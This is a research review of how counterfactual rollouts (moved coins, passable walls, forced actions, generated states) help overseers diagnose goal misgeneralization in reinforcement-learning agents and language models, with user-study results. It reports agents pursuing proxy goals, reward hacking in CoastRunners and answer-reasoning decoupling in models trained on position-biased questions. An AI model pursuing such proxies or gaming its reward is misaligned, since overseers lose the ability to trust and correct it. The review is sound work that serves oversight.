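# Which counterfactual rollouts help overseers diagnose goal misgeneralization

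## Goal misgeneralization and what an overseer must find out

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which an AI agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Throughout training, a proxy coincides with the goal the designers intended, and the agent learns to pursue the proxy instead. Nobody can see the difference until the agent meets a situation where the two goals conflict. It then pursues the proxy as skillfully as before.

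The overseer, the person who has to judge what such an agent has learned, usually cannot identify the proxy by inspecting the neural network. But the overseer can watch the agent act, particularly in situations that somebody has deliberately altered, for example by moving a coin or making a wall passable. Some alterations lead people to the right proxy, while others produce a striking failure that fits several explanations equally well, and people may settle on the wrong one. No experiment so far seems to have directly tested which alterations have which effect, so the evidence has to come from related research on how people imagine counterfactuals, what makes a test informative, and what users learn from watching agents.

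### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score, the reward, for the results. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes the screen's pixels as input and outputs a move. A rollout is a recorded run of a policy from some starting situation.

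A program generated training levels with widely varying layouts, but the coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, in levels where the coin lay at a random accessible spot. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Such a run is a counterfactual rollout, meaning a rollout in a situation deliberately altered from one the agent met or would normally meet.

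An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so measuring how often an agent runs past the coin requires a baseline. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so the coin seems to have still influenced it slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no influence. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. A single rollout in which the agent picks up the coin is therefore weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

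More varied training largely removed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test levels, and more randomization helped further. In their replication, Shah and colleagues scattered coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and the trained agent still found coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues built three more cases. In one maze game, the agent was a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Another maze agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get to the gem). If the designers wanted lines, that agent had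 learned a proxy. The third agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

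These results date from 2021 and 2022 and come from small networks in toy games. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found across more than 100 training histories that agents have coherent and partly predictable preferences among objects outside their training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) produced a counterpart of CoinRun in language models by training them on math questions whose correct answer was always option A.

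### What counts as goal misgeneralization

A trained agent can do badly in a new situation for other reasons, and an overseer has to keep them apart.

In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, and it had learned to do so alongside an expert partner that visited them correctly. When they flipped its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated competently past every obstacle, but it did so to follow the partner and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's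 visual input.

The other reason is a badly specified reward. The standard example, retold in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, and the designers assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The boat does well on the reward it was trained on, whereas the CoinRun agent does poorly on its own training reward in the altered levels, so an overseer can use the reward to tell the two cases apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together.

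Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. In the test situation, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behavior must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with some other goal. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

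Langosco and colleagues do not ask whether the agent could have pursued the intended goal. They ask whether its behavior looks goal-directed at all, and for this they use a formalism from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. There are two ways to describe a system that produced some trajectory $\tau$ (the sequence of states and actions in a rollout). One can describe it as a device, a fixed mapping $d$ from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, something that optimizes a reward function $R$. Each kind of description contains many possible members, so one averages over them, weighting each by its prior probability $\eta$:

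$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In words: it fails, and "it is pursuing some goal" explains the failure better than "it is running through a fixed set of responses". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each particular goal:

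$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

The researchers checked the definition on scripted trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. One script walked straight to the goal's former location. Its negative log probability (lower is better) was 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.9999. Another script moved at random until it came across a memorized path. Its figures were 72 and 69, and the probability that it was an agent was about 0.07.

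The separation is clean, but the problem is very small. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In CoinRun, people had to judge the agent by watching it.

### Four levels of success

An overseer who watches such an agent can succeed to different degrees.

1. Noticing a failure. The overseer sees that the agent does badly in some situation.
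2. Telling a wrong goal from incompetence. The overseer sees that the agent is still competent and is pursuing something other than the intended goal.
3. Naming the proxy. The overseer says what the agent pursues, and is right. Only this is a diagnosis.
4. Predicting behavior in an unseen situation. The overseer says beforehand what the agent will do in a situation of which nobody has yet shown a rollout.

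The formal definition roughly matches the overseer's tasks. Low test reward corresponds to noticing the problem, comparing $p_{\text{agt}}$ with $p_{\text{dev}}$ corresponds to telling a wrong goal from incompetence, and the distribution over $R$ corresponds to naming the proxy. The overseer would then use the named goal to predict the agent's behavior.

Overseers can often notice a failure easily because the score drops. Telling a wrong goal from incompetence is harder than the tidy examples suggest, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this difficulty among the reasons why the evidence for goal misgeneralization remained speculative. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the yellow gem experiment and found that the program shrinks the image before the agent receives it. The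 shrinking made the lines disappear about half of the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent that walks to the gem because it cannot see the red line has not shown a preference for yellow, and its behavior might not meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and most of their agents still preferred the gem to the red line. This result supports the original interpretation, which the original rollouts alone could not have established.

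With language models, there is sometimes a second source of evidence. After training on questions whose answer was always A, the model Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time on questions with shuffled answers, and its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.31. Accuracy alone would suggest a model that had lost its mathematics. But Mishra and colleagues also looked at the written reasoning. In about 29% of cases Llama's reasoning supported the correct answer while the model picked a wrong option, and in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the share was about 66%. In these cases at least, the ability was still there. (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an artificial extreme of this, in which a model's accuracy drops to zero on the very questions it can answer under another label.)

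### The passable wall

Suppose an overseer has watched the CoinRun agent miss the coin and has correctly concluded that it is competent but pursuing some other goal. That goal could be "move right" or "go to the wall", because the wall is at the right end of the level wherever the coin is. Both are candidate goals, meaning goals that would explain the behavior seen so far. Further rollouts that move the coin but not the wall would not distinguish between them.

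To test whether their agent's goal was to reach the end wall or to move right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An agent with the first goal should stop at the wall, or come back after overshooting. Their agent went through and kept moving right every time it reached the wall (n=114), so "move right" is the correct description of the two.

The more instructive results come from inside the system. The training method uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides the actor's learning. An overseer with access to the critic might reasonably consult it to find out what goal the agent is pursuing. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Attribution maps, which mark the parts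 of the picture that most affect the estimate, highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. In the runs with the passable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. These results all suggest that the agent's goal is the wall, yet the actor ran straight through it.

An overseer who trusted the critic would have noticed the failure and correctly attributed it to a wrong goal rather than incompetence, but would then have named the wrong proxy, with evidence that seemed good. Ordinary levels would never have revealed the error, because an agent that moves right and an agent that seeks the wall end up in the same place. Only the prediction for the passable wall was wrong. Predicting behavior in an unseen situation is therefore a stricter test of a diagnosis than checking how well it fits the rollouts that suggested it.

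The experiment eliminated one candidate goal, but it did not establish that the agent's goal is to "move right". An agent that heads for the furthest point it can reach and an agent that merely favors rightward moves would both have gone through the wall.

Later work on the maze agents shows how imprecise such names can be. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a cheese-seeking agent from Langosco and colleagues that had been trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five region at the top right. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, though an overseer who had seen it ignore the cheese a few times might have called it a corner-seeker. A simple statistical model predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, better than any such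 name would, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision point to the cheese in steps, and from the decision point to the cheese in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals depending on the context, and that closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of cheese.

The name "yellow object" has a different defect. After training over 1,000 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the preference comes largely from the color channel through which an agent happens to detect its target. A screen image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either red or green, and which it uses is arbitrary. When the researchers offered a green line against the yellow gem, many agents took the line, although an agent seeking yellow objects would take the gem. Others,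 trained identically except for the random seed, took the gem. In Brown and Young's mazes, which used another set of objects, shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did. It seems that an overseer cannot assume a diagnosis of one trained policy applies to another just because their training looked alike.

### Why a wrong name leads to a wrong repair

Even when everybody can see that the agent misses the coin, the overseer needs to identify the exact proxy it is pursuing. The overseer, or somebody who relies on the overseer, will want to repair the agent, and the right repair depends on which proxy it learned.

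The most basic error is to mistake a wrong goal for incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates how good those results are. Better predictions will help if the agent fails because it predicts poorly, but they can make things worse if its estimates of what is good are biased, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Blaming the reward function would not help in CoinRun either. If the coin's value were raised from 10 to 1,000 but the coin still lay at the right end of every level, running right would still collect the full reward.

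A wrong name for the proxy does its damage in the choice of new training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply the concept needed here. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. The level is non-distinguishing if

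$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy in the best possible way. Note that the definition is relative to a particular $\tilde R$. A level can distinguish the coin from one proxy and fail to distinguish it from another.

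Suppose an overseer believes that the CoinRun agent seeks the wall, when it has actually learned to move right. The overseer might retrain it on levels that have tall walls in various places but none at the end, with the coin still at the far right. An agent that sought walls would lose reward in these levels and have to learn something else. This agent passes the new walls like any other obstacle and collects the coin every time, so the new levels are all non-distinguishing for "move right". The overseer would see an excellent training score and believe the fault was fixed, but the agent would still run past a coin placed elsewhere.

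An overseer could fix the agent without knowing which proxy it had learned, because randomizing the coin's position breaks the coin's link with both the wall and the right-hand side. The 2% result shows how well this can work. But someone has to think of varying the coin's position, and the position has to matter in enough of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid games with different shares of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing misgeneralizing agents until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, and in the third 1% was enough. (Training that favors high-regret levels, where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, usually needed fewer.) The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to hold in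 other environments.

Retraining on the right kind of variation also doesn't always remove the proxy everywhere. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps on math questions with shuffled answers. Some models recovered well, but the models from two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B training runs still chose option A on roughly 84% of a small set of questions from other subjects, such as biology and formal logic. An overseer who had described the proxy as "option A in math questions" would have had no reason to test those subjects.

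## Kinds of counterfactual rollout and what people learn from them

To find out what the CoinRun agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues altered the level, by moving the coin or making the wall passable, and then ran the trained policy. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), which tries to make trained agents understandable to people, have tried other changes. They have forced agents to take actions the agents would not have chosen, swapped one policy for another, and used image generators to draw situations in which an agent would supposedly act differently. Several groups have also tested whether such material helps people, usually people with no technical background. It often does, but how much depends heavily on the task they are given.

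### What changes and what stays the same

Each kind of alteration changes one part of the setup, keeps the rest constant, and so answers its own question.

| Change | Constant | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The policy and the rules of the environment | How does the agent behave in places where it seldom or never started? |
| One feature of the scene | The policy and the rest of the scene | Does this feature affect what the agent does? |
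| One action, after which the policy continues | The situation up to that action, and the policy | What would have followed from an action the agent rejected? |
| The policy | The starting state and the environment | What would a different strategy have led to? |
| A generated image of an altered state | The policy | What would have to look different for the agent to choose another action? |

A new starting state usually differs from the familiar ones in many ways at once. This is also true of the varied states from which *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) shows users an agent's behavior. If the agent does something odd in such a state, the overseer cannot tell which difference was responsible. Changing only one feature removes this ambiguity, especially if the overseer also sees the original rollout. A contrastive pair is two rollouts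 shown together that differ in one stated respect, such as one from a CoinRun level with the coin at the end and one from the same level with the coin in the middle.

However, the changed feature has to be relevant to the task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports tests of two robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tests included nuisance changes, which should not matter to the task, and counterfactual changes, which should. In all four sets of tasks, both models did better under every nuisance change than under any counterfactual one. Under the counterfactual changes called Swap and Task, they scored at least 42 points below their normal level. An overseer who had tried only the nuisance changes would have thought the models were doing well.

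Another kind of rollout forces the agent to take an action it would not have chosen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a tool that does this. At some point in a rollout, COViz makes the agent take the action it ranks second, then lets the policy continue for a few steps. One video shows both futures, with the rejected one drawn as a red rectangle that moves away from the agent's actual path. The difference between the two futures suggests what the agent was trying to get or avoid.

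One weakness of this method is that the agent can undo the forced action. Amitai and colleagues first tried picking moments when the agent rated its best action far above the alternative. In their driving game, the agent then had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two futures looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions instead.

*ACTER* (2024) describes a program that takes a failure, such as a car crash, and looks for a similar series of actions that would have prevented it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other methods that let the user propose the actions. ACTER's program first checks whether the new actions would have worked with all random events exactly as they were, then simulates other random events to see how often the actions would still work. In a highway game, the average chance of still avoiding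 the crash was 0.85. In a farming game, where the weather varies, the average chance of success was 0, so the advice held only for the weather of the original episode. An overseer who sees a single altered rollout needs to know whether random events were held constant, since otherwise luck could explain the difference.

Overseers also learn little about an agent's goal from seeing how it could have avoided a crash. Braking might have saved a car whether it crashed because it was pursuing speed or because it misjudged a gap.

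Replacing the policy is the most drastic change. *TalkToAgent* (2025) presents a system in which a user describes an alternative strategy in words and a language model writes it as a program. The model sometimes writes the wrong program, so the system includes a debugging component, which substantially reduced failures in a test with ten requests. The resulting rollout mainly tells the overseer about the new strategy. It bears on the original agent's goal only by comparison, for instance if the new policy is known to seek the end wall and the original agent parts ways with it. (Side-by-side videos of two trained policies work on the same principle.)

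The method in the last row of the table produces a picture of a single state, which is not strictly a rollout. For an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, a program searches for a minimally different state $s'$ in which the agent would take a chosen other action $a'$, and draws that state. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the game Pacman. The agent takes a detour to reach a pill, and the viewer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or failed to find the shorter path. In the generated picture the ghost is gone and the agent takes the direct path, which suggests that the ghost was the reason for the detour. Most user studies of counterfactuals for game-playing agents have used such pictures. In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* still described counterfactual methods of this type as confined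 to simplified environments like grid worlds and Atari games.

### When the altered situation could not occur

A generated picture can show a situation that could not occur, or show the agent doing something it would not do in that situation.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to generate such pictures for agents that play from images. In one example, from the submarine game Seaquest, the generator drew the player's submarine in two places at once, although it had never seen two submarines in training. Viewers can see this sort of error, but they can't see when a picture is wrong about the agent's action, which is common. Huber and colleagues fed generated pictures back to the agents to check whether they took the action that the pictures were supposed to lead to. Depending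 on the agent, they did so in only 17% to 28% of cases with the method of Olson and colleagues, and in 46% to 70% with Huber and colleagues' own method, which trains the image generator more directly on the agent's choices. The agents had five or six actions to choose from, so these rates are better than they look, but a viewer would still often have learned something false. A rollout in a simulator cannot have this fault, because the viewer sees what the agent actually did.

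Using only real frames from the game doesn't solve the problem either. As a comparison, Olson and colleagues searched 25 million recorded frames for one in which the agent had acted differently, choosing the frame closest to the current one in the agent's internal representation. The closest match sometimes had many more or fewer enemies, or came from just after the game had restarted. These frames are realistic, but they differ from the original in so many ways that the viewer cannot tell which difference mattered.

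Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, argue that two states can look alike and still be far apart in the game. They therefore search for states that the agent could get to from the current state $x$ by some sequence of actions $A$. Their program minimizes

$$L=\alpha\,|A|+\beta\Big(1-\prod_{a\in A}p(a)\Big)+\gamma\Big(1-P\big[M(x')=a'\big]\Big),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent itself would choose action $a$, $x'$ is the state at the end of the sequence, and $M(x')=a'$ means that the agent takes the desired action there. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative importance of a short path, a path typical of the agent, and a result that survives chance events.

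They justify the middle term with an example. An agent has to pick up a red or blue key and then open a door. Someone asks why the agent isn't going to the door yet, and the program answers that the agent would go if it had the red key. If the agent always prefers the blue key, this answer is true but misleading, because it suggests that the agent is interested in the red key.

In a small grid world, all the states RACCER found were possible under the rules and led to the desired action. Of the pictures generated by Huber and colleagues' method, 76% were possible and 58% led to the desired action, although that method was designed for images and may be at a disadvantage in a grid. But RACCER found nothing for 123 requests, about a quarter of the total. In 80 of these cases, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

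Requiring reachability seems too strict for diagnosing goal misgeneralization. No sequence of moves in a CoinRun training level puts the coin in the middle, so a search limited to reachable situations would never have produced the levels that exposed the agent's misgeneralized goal. The passable wall even broke the rules of the game. These situations were useful because the policy ran in them and remained competent, unlike in the levels with altered contrast. The red key is still a warning to overseers that a situation the agent would never bring about can draw attention to an object that plays no part in its usual behavior.

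### How to measure whether people understood

Many XRL studies have asked people whether they found an explanation clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record opinions and do not show whether anyone can use the explanation. For debugging, they propose testing people in the following ways:

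- **Next action.** People predict what the agent will do next. This is easy to check, but it can be easy to guess, and in a task of a thousand steps a single action explains little.
- **Goal.** People choose the agent's overall goal from a list. The researcher has to train a separate agent for each goal, with a separate reward.
- **Sub-goal.** People predict what the agent will try to do over the next few actions. There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand.
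- **Counterfactual.** People say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Explanations that are themselves counterfactuals tend to contain the answer.
- **Time.** The researcher records how long people take, which is easy to measure but very noisy.

Choosing the goal from a list comes closest to diagnosis, but it is easier than overseeing a misgeneralizing agent, because the overseer has no list and may never think of the right proxy. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend rewards that do not overlap, so that there is a clear correct answer, whereas a proxy overlaps with the intended goal throughout training. Predicting the next action in a new situation resembles the strictest of the four levels of success, but only if the candidate goals lead to different actions there.

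### An agent that could not see its own ship

The study by Olson and colleagues is the best evidence that altered situations can reveal a hidden fault. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots descending aliens. One agent was normal, and the other had the part of the screen containing its ship masked. They chose this fault because it was hard to notice. By contrast, an agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers, and an agent that saw only half of the screen played only in that half. After much longer training, the agent that could not see its ship scored about as well as the normal one.

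Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and which object it could not see, out of the aliens, the bullets, the ship and the barriers. Next they went through 20 situations, ten for each agent. Each situation came with an altered frame in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a version with the differences highlighted. For each one, they noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their notes and answered the questions again.

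Half of the participants saw generated frames. In this group, 17 of 30 people (57%) picked the flawed agent after the videos, and 27 (90%) did so at the end. None correctly named the flaw after the videos, but 60% did at the end, compared with about 25% expected from guessing among four objects. The other half saw the closest real frames, and the number who picked the flawed agent fell from 19 of 30 (63%) to 14 (47%), though this drop may be due to chance (p = 0.14). Olson and colleagues write that this group improved significantly, but their own counts contradict this. Both groups followed the same steps, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the first group's large gain.

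The gain is surprising because Huber and colleagues later found that only 17% of such pictures made this flawed agent take the promised action. They suggest that people could spot the fault just by noticing that the ship always stayed in place in the flawed agent's generated pictures, while other objects came and went. The ship did move in some of the real frames, which hid the fault. People could therefore reach the right answer from pictures that were mostly wrong about the agent's choices.

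In CoinRun, the equivalent would be noticing that the agent almost entirely ignores the coin. That would be progress, but it wouldn't show what the agent pursues instead.

### What an agent values

Huber and colleagues set a task closer to naming a proxy. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pills and avoids ghosts, except for a short time after eating a power pill, when the ghosts turn blue and the player can eat them. The first agent was trained on the normal score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. The second got a reward only for power pills, and the third for every step it survived. Participants saw five situations for each agent, together with the action it took, and picked up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They got a point for an agent if they picked the right object and no wrong one, so the maximum was three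 points. (Picking Pacman itself did not count against them.)

People who saw only the original situations averaged 0.8 points. The average was 1.18 with counterfactual pictures from the older method by Olson and colleagues, and 1.65 with pictures from the new method. The difference between the new method and no pictures was highly significant (p = 0.001), but it may be somewhat inflated. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed those who never looked at the counterfactual pictures. The group without these pictures therefore kept all 30 members, while the new method's group kept 23, who may have been more attentive on average.

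The better understanding did not help participants choose between agents. When asked which of two agents they would send to play for points and which to survive longer, the groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues think this choice requires knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. For example, people often assume that the agent that survives longest will also get the most points, but an aggressive agent can earn more from blue ghosts. An overseer could likewise name a proxy correctly and still be wrong about its consequences.

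Amitai and colleagues tested forced actions with a similar question. They trained three agents to drive on a highway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. Participants saw four situations per agent and judged which of two behaviors the agent prioritized. One group saw plain clips. A second saw the COViz videos, which showed the outcomes of both the action the agent chose and one it rejected. A third saw bar charts of the agent's expected reward of each type (reward decomposition), and a fourth saw both the videos and the charts.

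| What participants saw | Share correct, first study (115 people) | Share correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clips | 0.31 | not tested |
| Chosen and rejected futures | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward charts | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either method alone. Each question named two behaviors, so random guessing should have been right half of the time, yet Amitai and colleagues describe the separate methods as better than random guessing. These numbers give little reason to think that seeing one rejected action is enough to work out what an agent values. The combination helped most with an agent for which two rewarded behaviors, changing lanes and keeping right, tended to occur together. Telling those two apart resembles the overseer's problem of telling a proxy from the intended goal.

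An overseer may not have these charts, though, because they require a network built to estimate each type of reward separately. They also cover only the rewards that the designers defined, so a proxy such as "move right" would have no bar. And an agent's estimates of future reward can point to the wrong goal, as in CoinRun.

People's preferences poorly predicted which methods helped them. In the second study, where everyone tried all three methods, 57% ranked the videos alone first and 53% ranked the combination last.

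### Predicting what the agent will do

Gajcin and Dusparic tested how well people could predict an agent's actions after studying counterfactual states. In their grid world, an agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees or walls can block the way. One agent went around walls to save costs, and another chopped through them to save time. For each agent, participants studied ten situations. Each situation came with two altered states, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. Participants then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without any explanations. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's reachable states were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the 58 who had seen pictures from Huber and colleagues' method (p = 0.0185).

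The difference is small, and there was no group without explanations, so reachable states may have helped a little, or the other pictures may have done harm. Participants then had to say which agent would keep costs down and which would finish quickly. Those who had seen RACCER's states chose correctly 53.17% of the time, and the others 58.62%. The difference was not significant, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many people could evidently predict individual actions without grasping the preference behind them, even though the two agents differed in a fairly simple way. A good score at predicting actions in familiar kinds of situations should therefore not count as a diagnosis.

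### Which feature misled the robot

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, come closest to testing contrastive pairs of actual rollouts. In their example, a household robot that has learned to fetch mugs but has never seen a glass one crashes into the coffee table when asked to fetch one. The owner might blame the table, the mug's location or its material. If the owner also sees the robot succeed in the same scene with a ceramic mug, it becomes clear that the material is probably the cause.

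To find such a scene, the program needs a demonstration of what the user wanted. It then tries out changes to the objects in the scene and looks for the smallest change after which the policy acts as the user did:

$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s_0')_i^j\neq\Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad |a_t^{\text{cf}}-a_t^{h}|<\epsilon\ \text{ for all } t.$$

Here $\Phi$ lists the properties of the objects, such as the color of object $i$. The sum counts how many properties differ between the failed scene $s_0'$ and the altered scene $s_0^{\text{cf}}$. The condition requires that the policy's action in the altered scene, $a_t^{\text{cf}}$, stay within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the user's action $a_t^h$ at every step.

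In a pilot study, five people tried to identify which properties mattered for a robot-arm task without seeing counterfactuals, and none of them did better than chance. Two included too many properties because they did not know what the robot would react to. The other three left out properties because they did not imagine how the scene could vary. For example, if the goal object was a pan, they assumed it would always be a pan.

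In the main experiment, 20 participants each completed 12 tasks from two simple navigation games and the robot-arm simulator. In each task, they watched the failure and named the object and property they thought had caused it, then watched the counterfactual rollout and answered again. Their answers were significantly more accurate after the counterfactual in all three environments (p < 0.001). The gain was largest with the robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colors.

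Peng and colleagues call this a between-subject experiment, but in the procedure they describe, everyone answered first without the counterfactual and then with it. Some of the improvement may come from having a second try. The counterfactual also nearly revealed the answer, since the program had already found the property that made the difference. If the cause was not among the listed properties, there was no counterfactual to show, and its absence was also a clue.

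In some tasks, the property the program changed was part of what the user wanted. If the user wanted the agent to "go to the *blue* object", for example, a rollout in which it went to a red object was not a solution. Participants recognized such cases 79% of the time. An overseer also has to distinguish what affects the agent from what should affect it.

Most of these failures came from policies encountering unfamiliar objects, and Peng and colleagues did not ask what the robot was pursuing. In CoinRun, their search would look for the smallest change that makes the agent collect the coin, which would probably be moving the coin back to the end of the level. The overseer would learn that the coin's position matters, but both "move right" and "go to the wall" would remain possible goals.

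### Four goals for Ms. Pacman

The most direct test of whether people can identify an agent's goal comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward:

- eating dots;
- eating energy pills (another name for power pills) and then the blue ghosts;
- surviving;
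- losing a life as quickly as possible.

They included the last goal because no human player would normally have it, and a person debugging an agent has to be able to recognize goals that make no sense to people.

One hundred people took part online. For each question they saw a situation from the game and one kind of explanation of the agent's behavior, chose one of the four goals, and rated their confidence. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind:

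- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during its training;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
- a description in words of the agent's next action;
- a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that most influenced the agent's next action.

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
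|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People did better than chance on all four goals only with the videos. With them, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with 5 to 9 people with each of the other explanations. But people still got almost half of the answers wrong with the videos, although the researchers had chosen goals that should lead to visibly different behavior.

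When people misjudged the agent that ate dots or the agent that tried to lose a life, they most often thought it was after energy pills and ghosts. For the agent that ate dots, 46% chose that goal and only 41% gave the right answer. An agent that moves through the maze eating dots will also eat energy pills on its way, so the wrong goal fits much of what the viewer sees. People were better at recognizing the agent that was after pills and ghosts, which they identified correctly 69.3% of the time. For the agent that tried to lose a life, 45% were right, 28% chose pills and ghosts, and 21% chose survival. An agent that runs toward ghosts to be caught could look like one that is hunting them.

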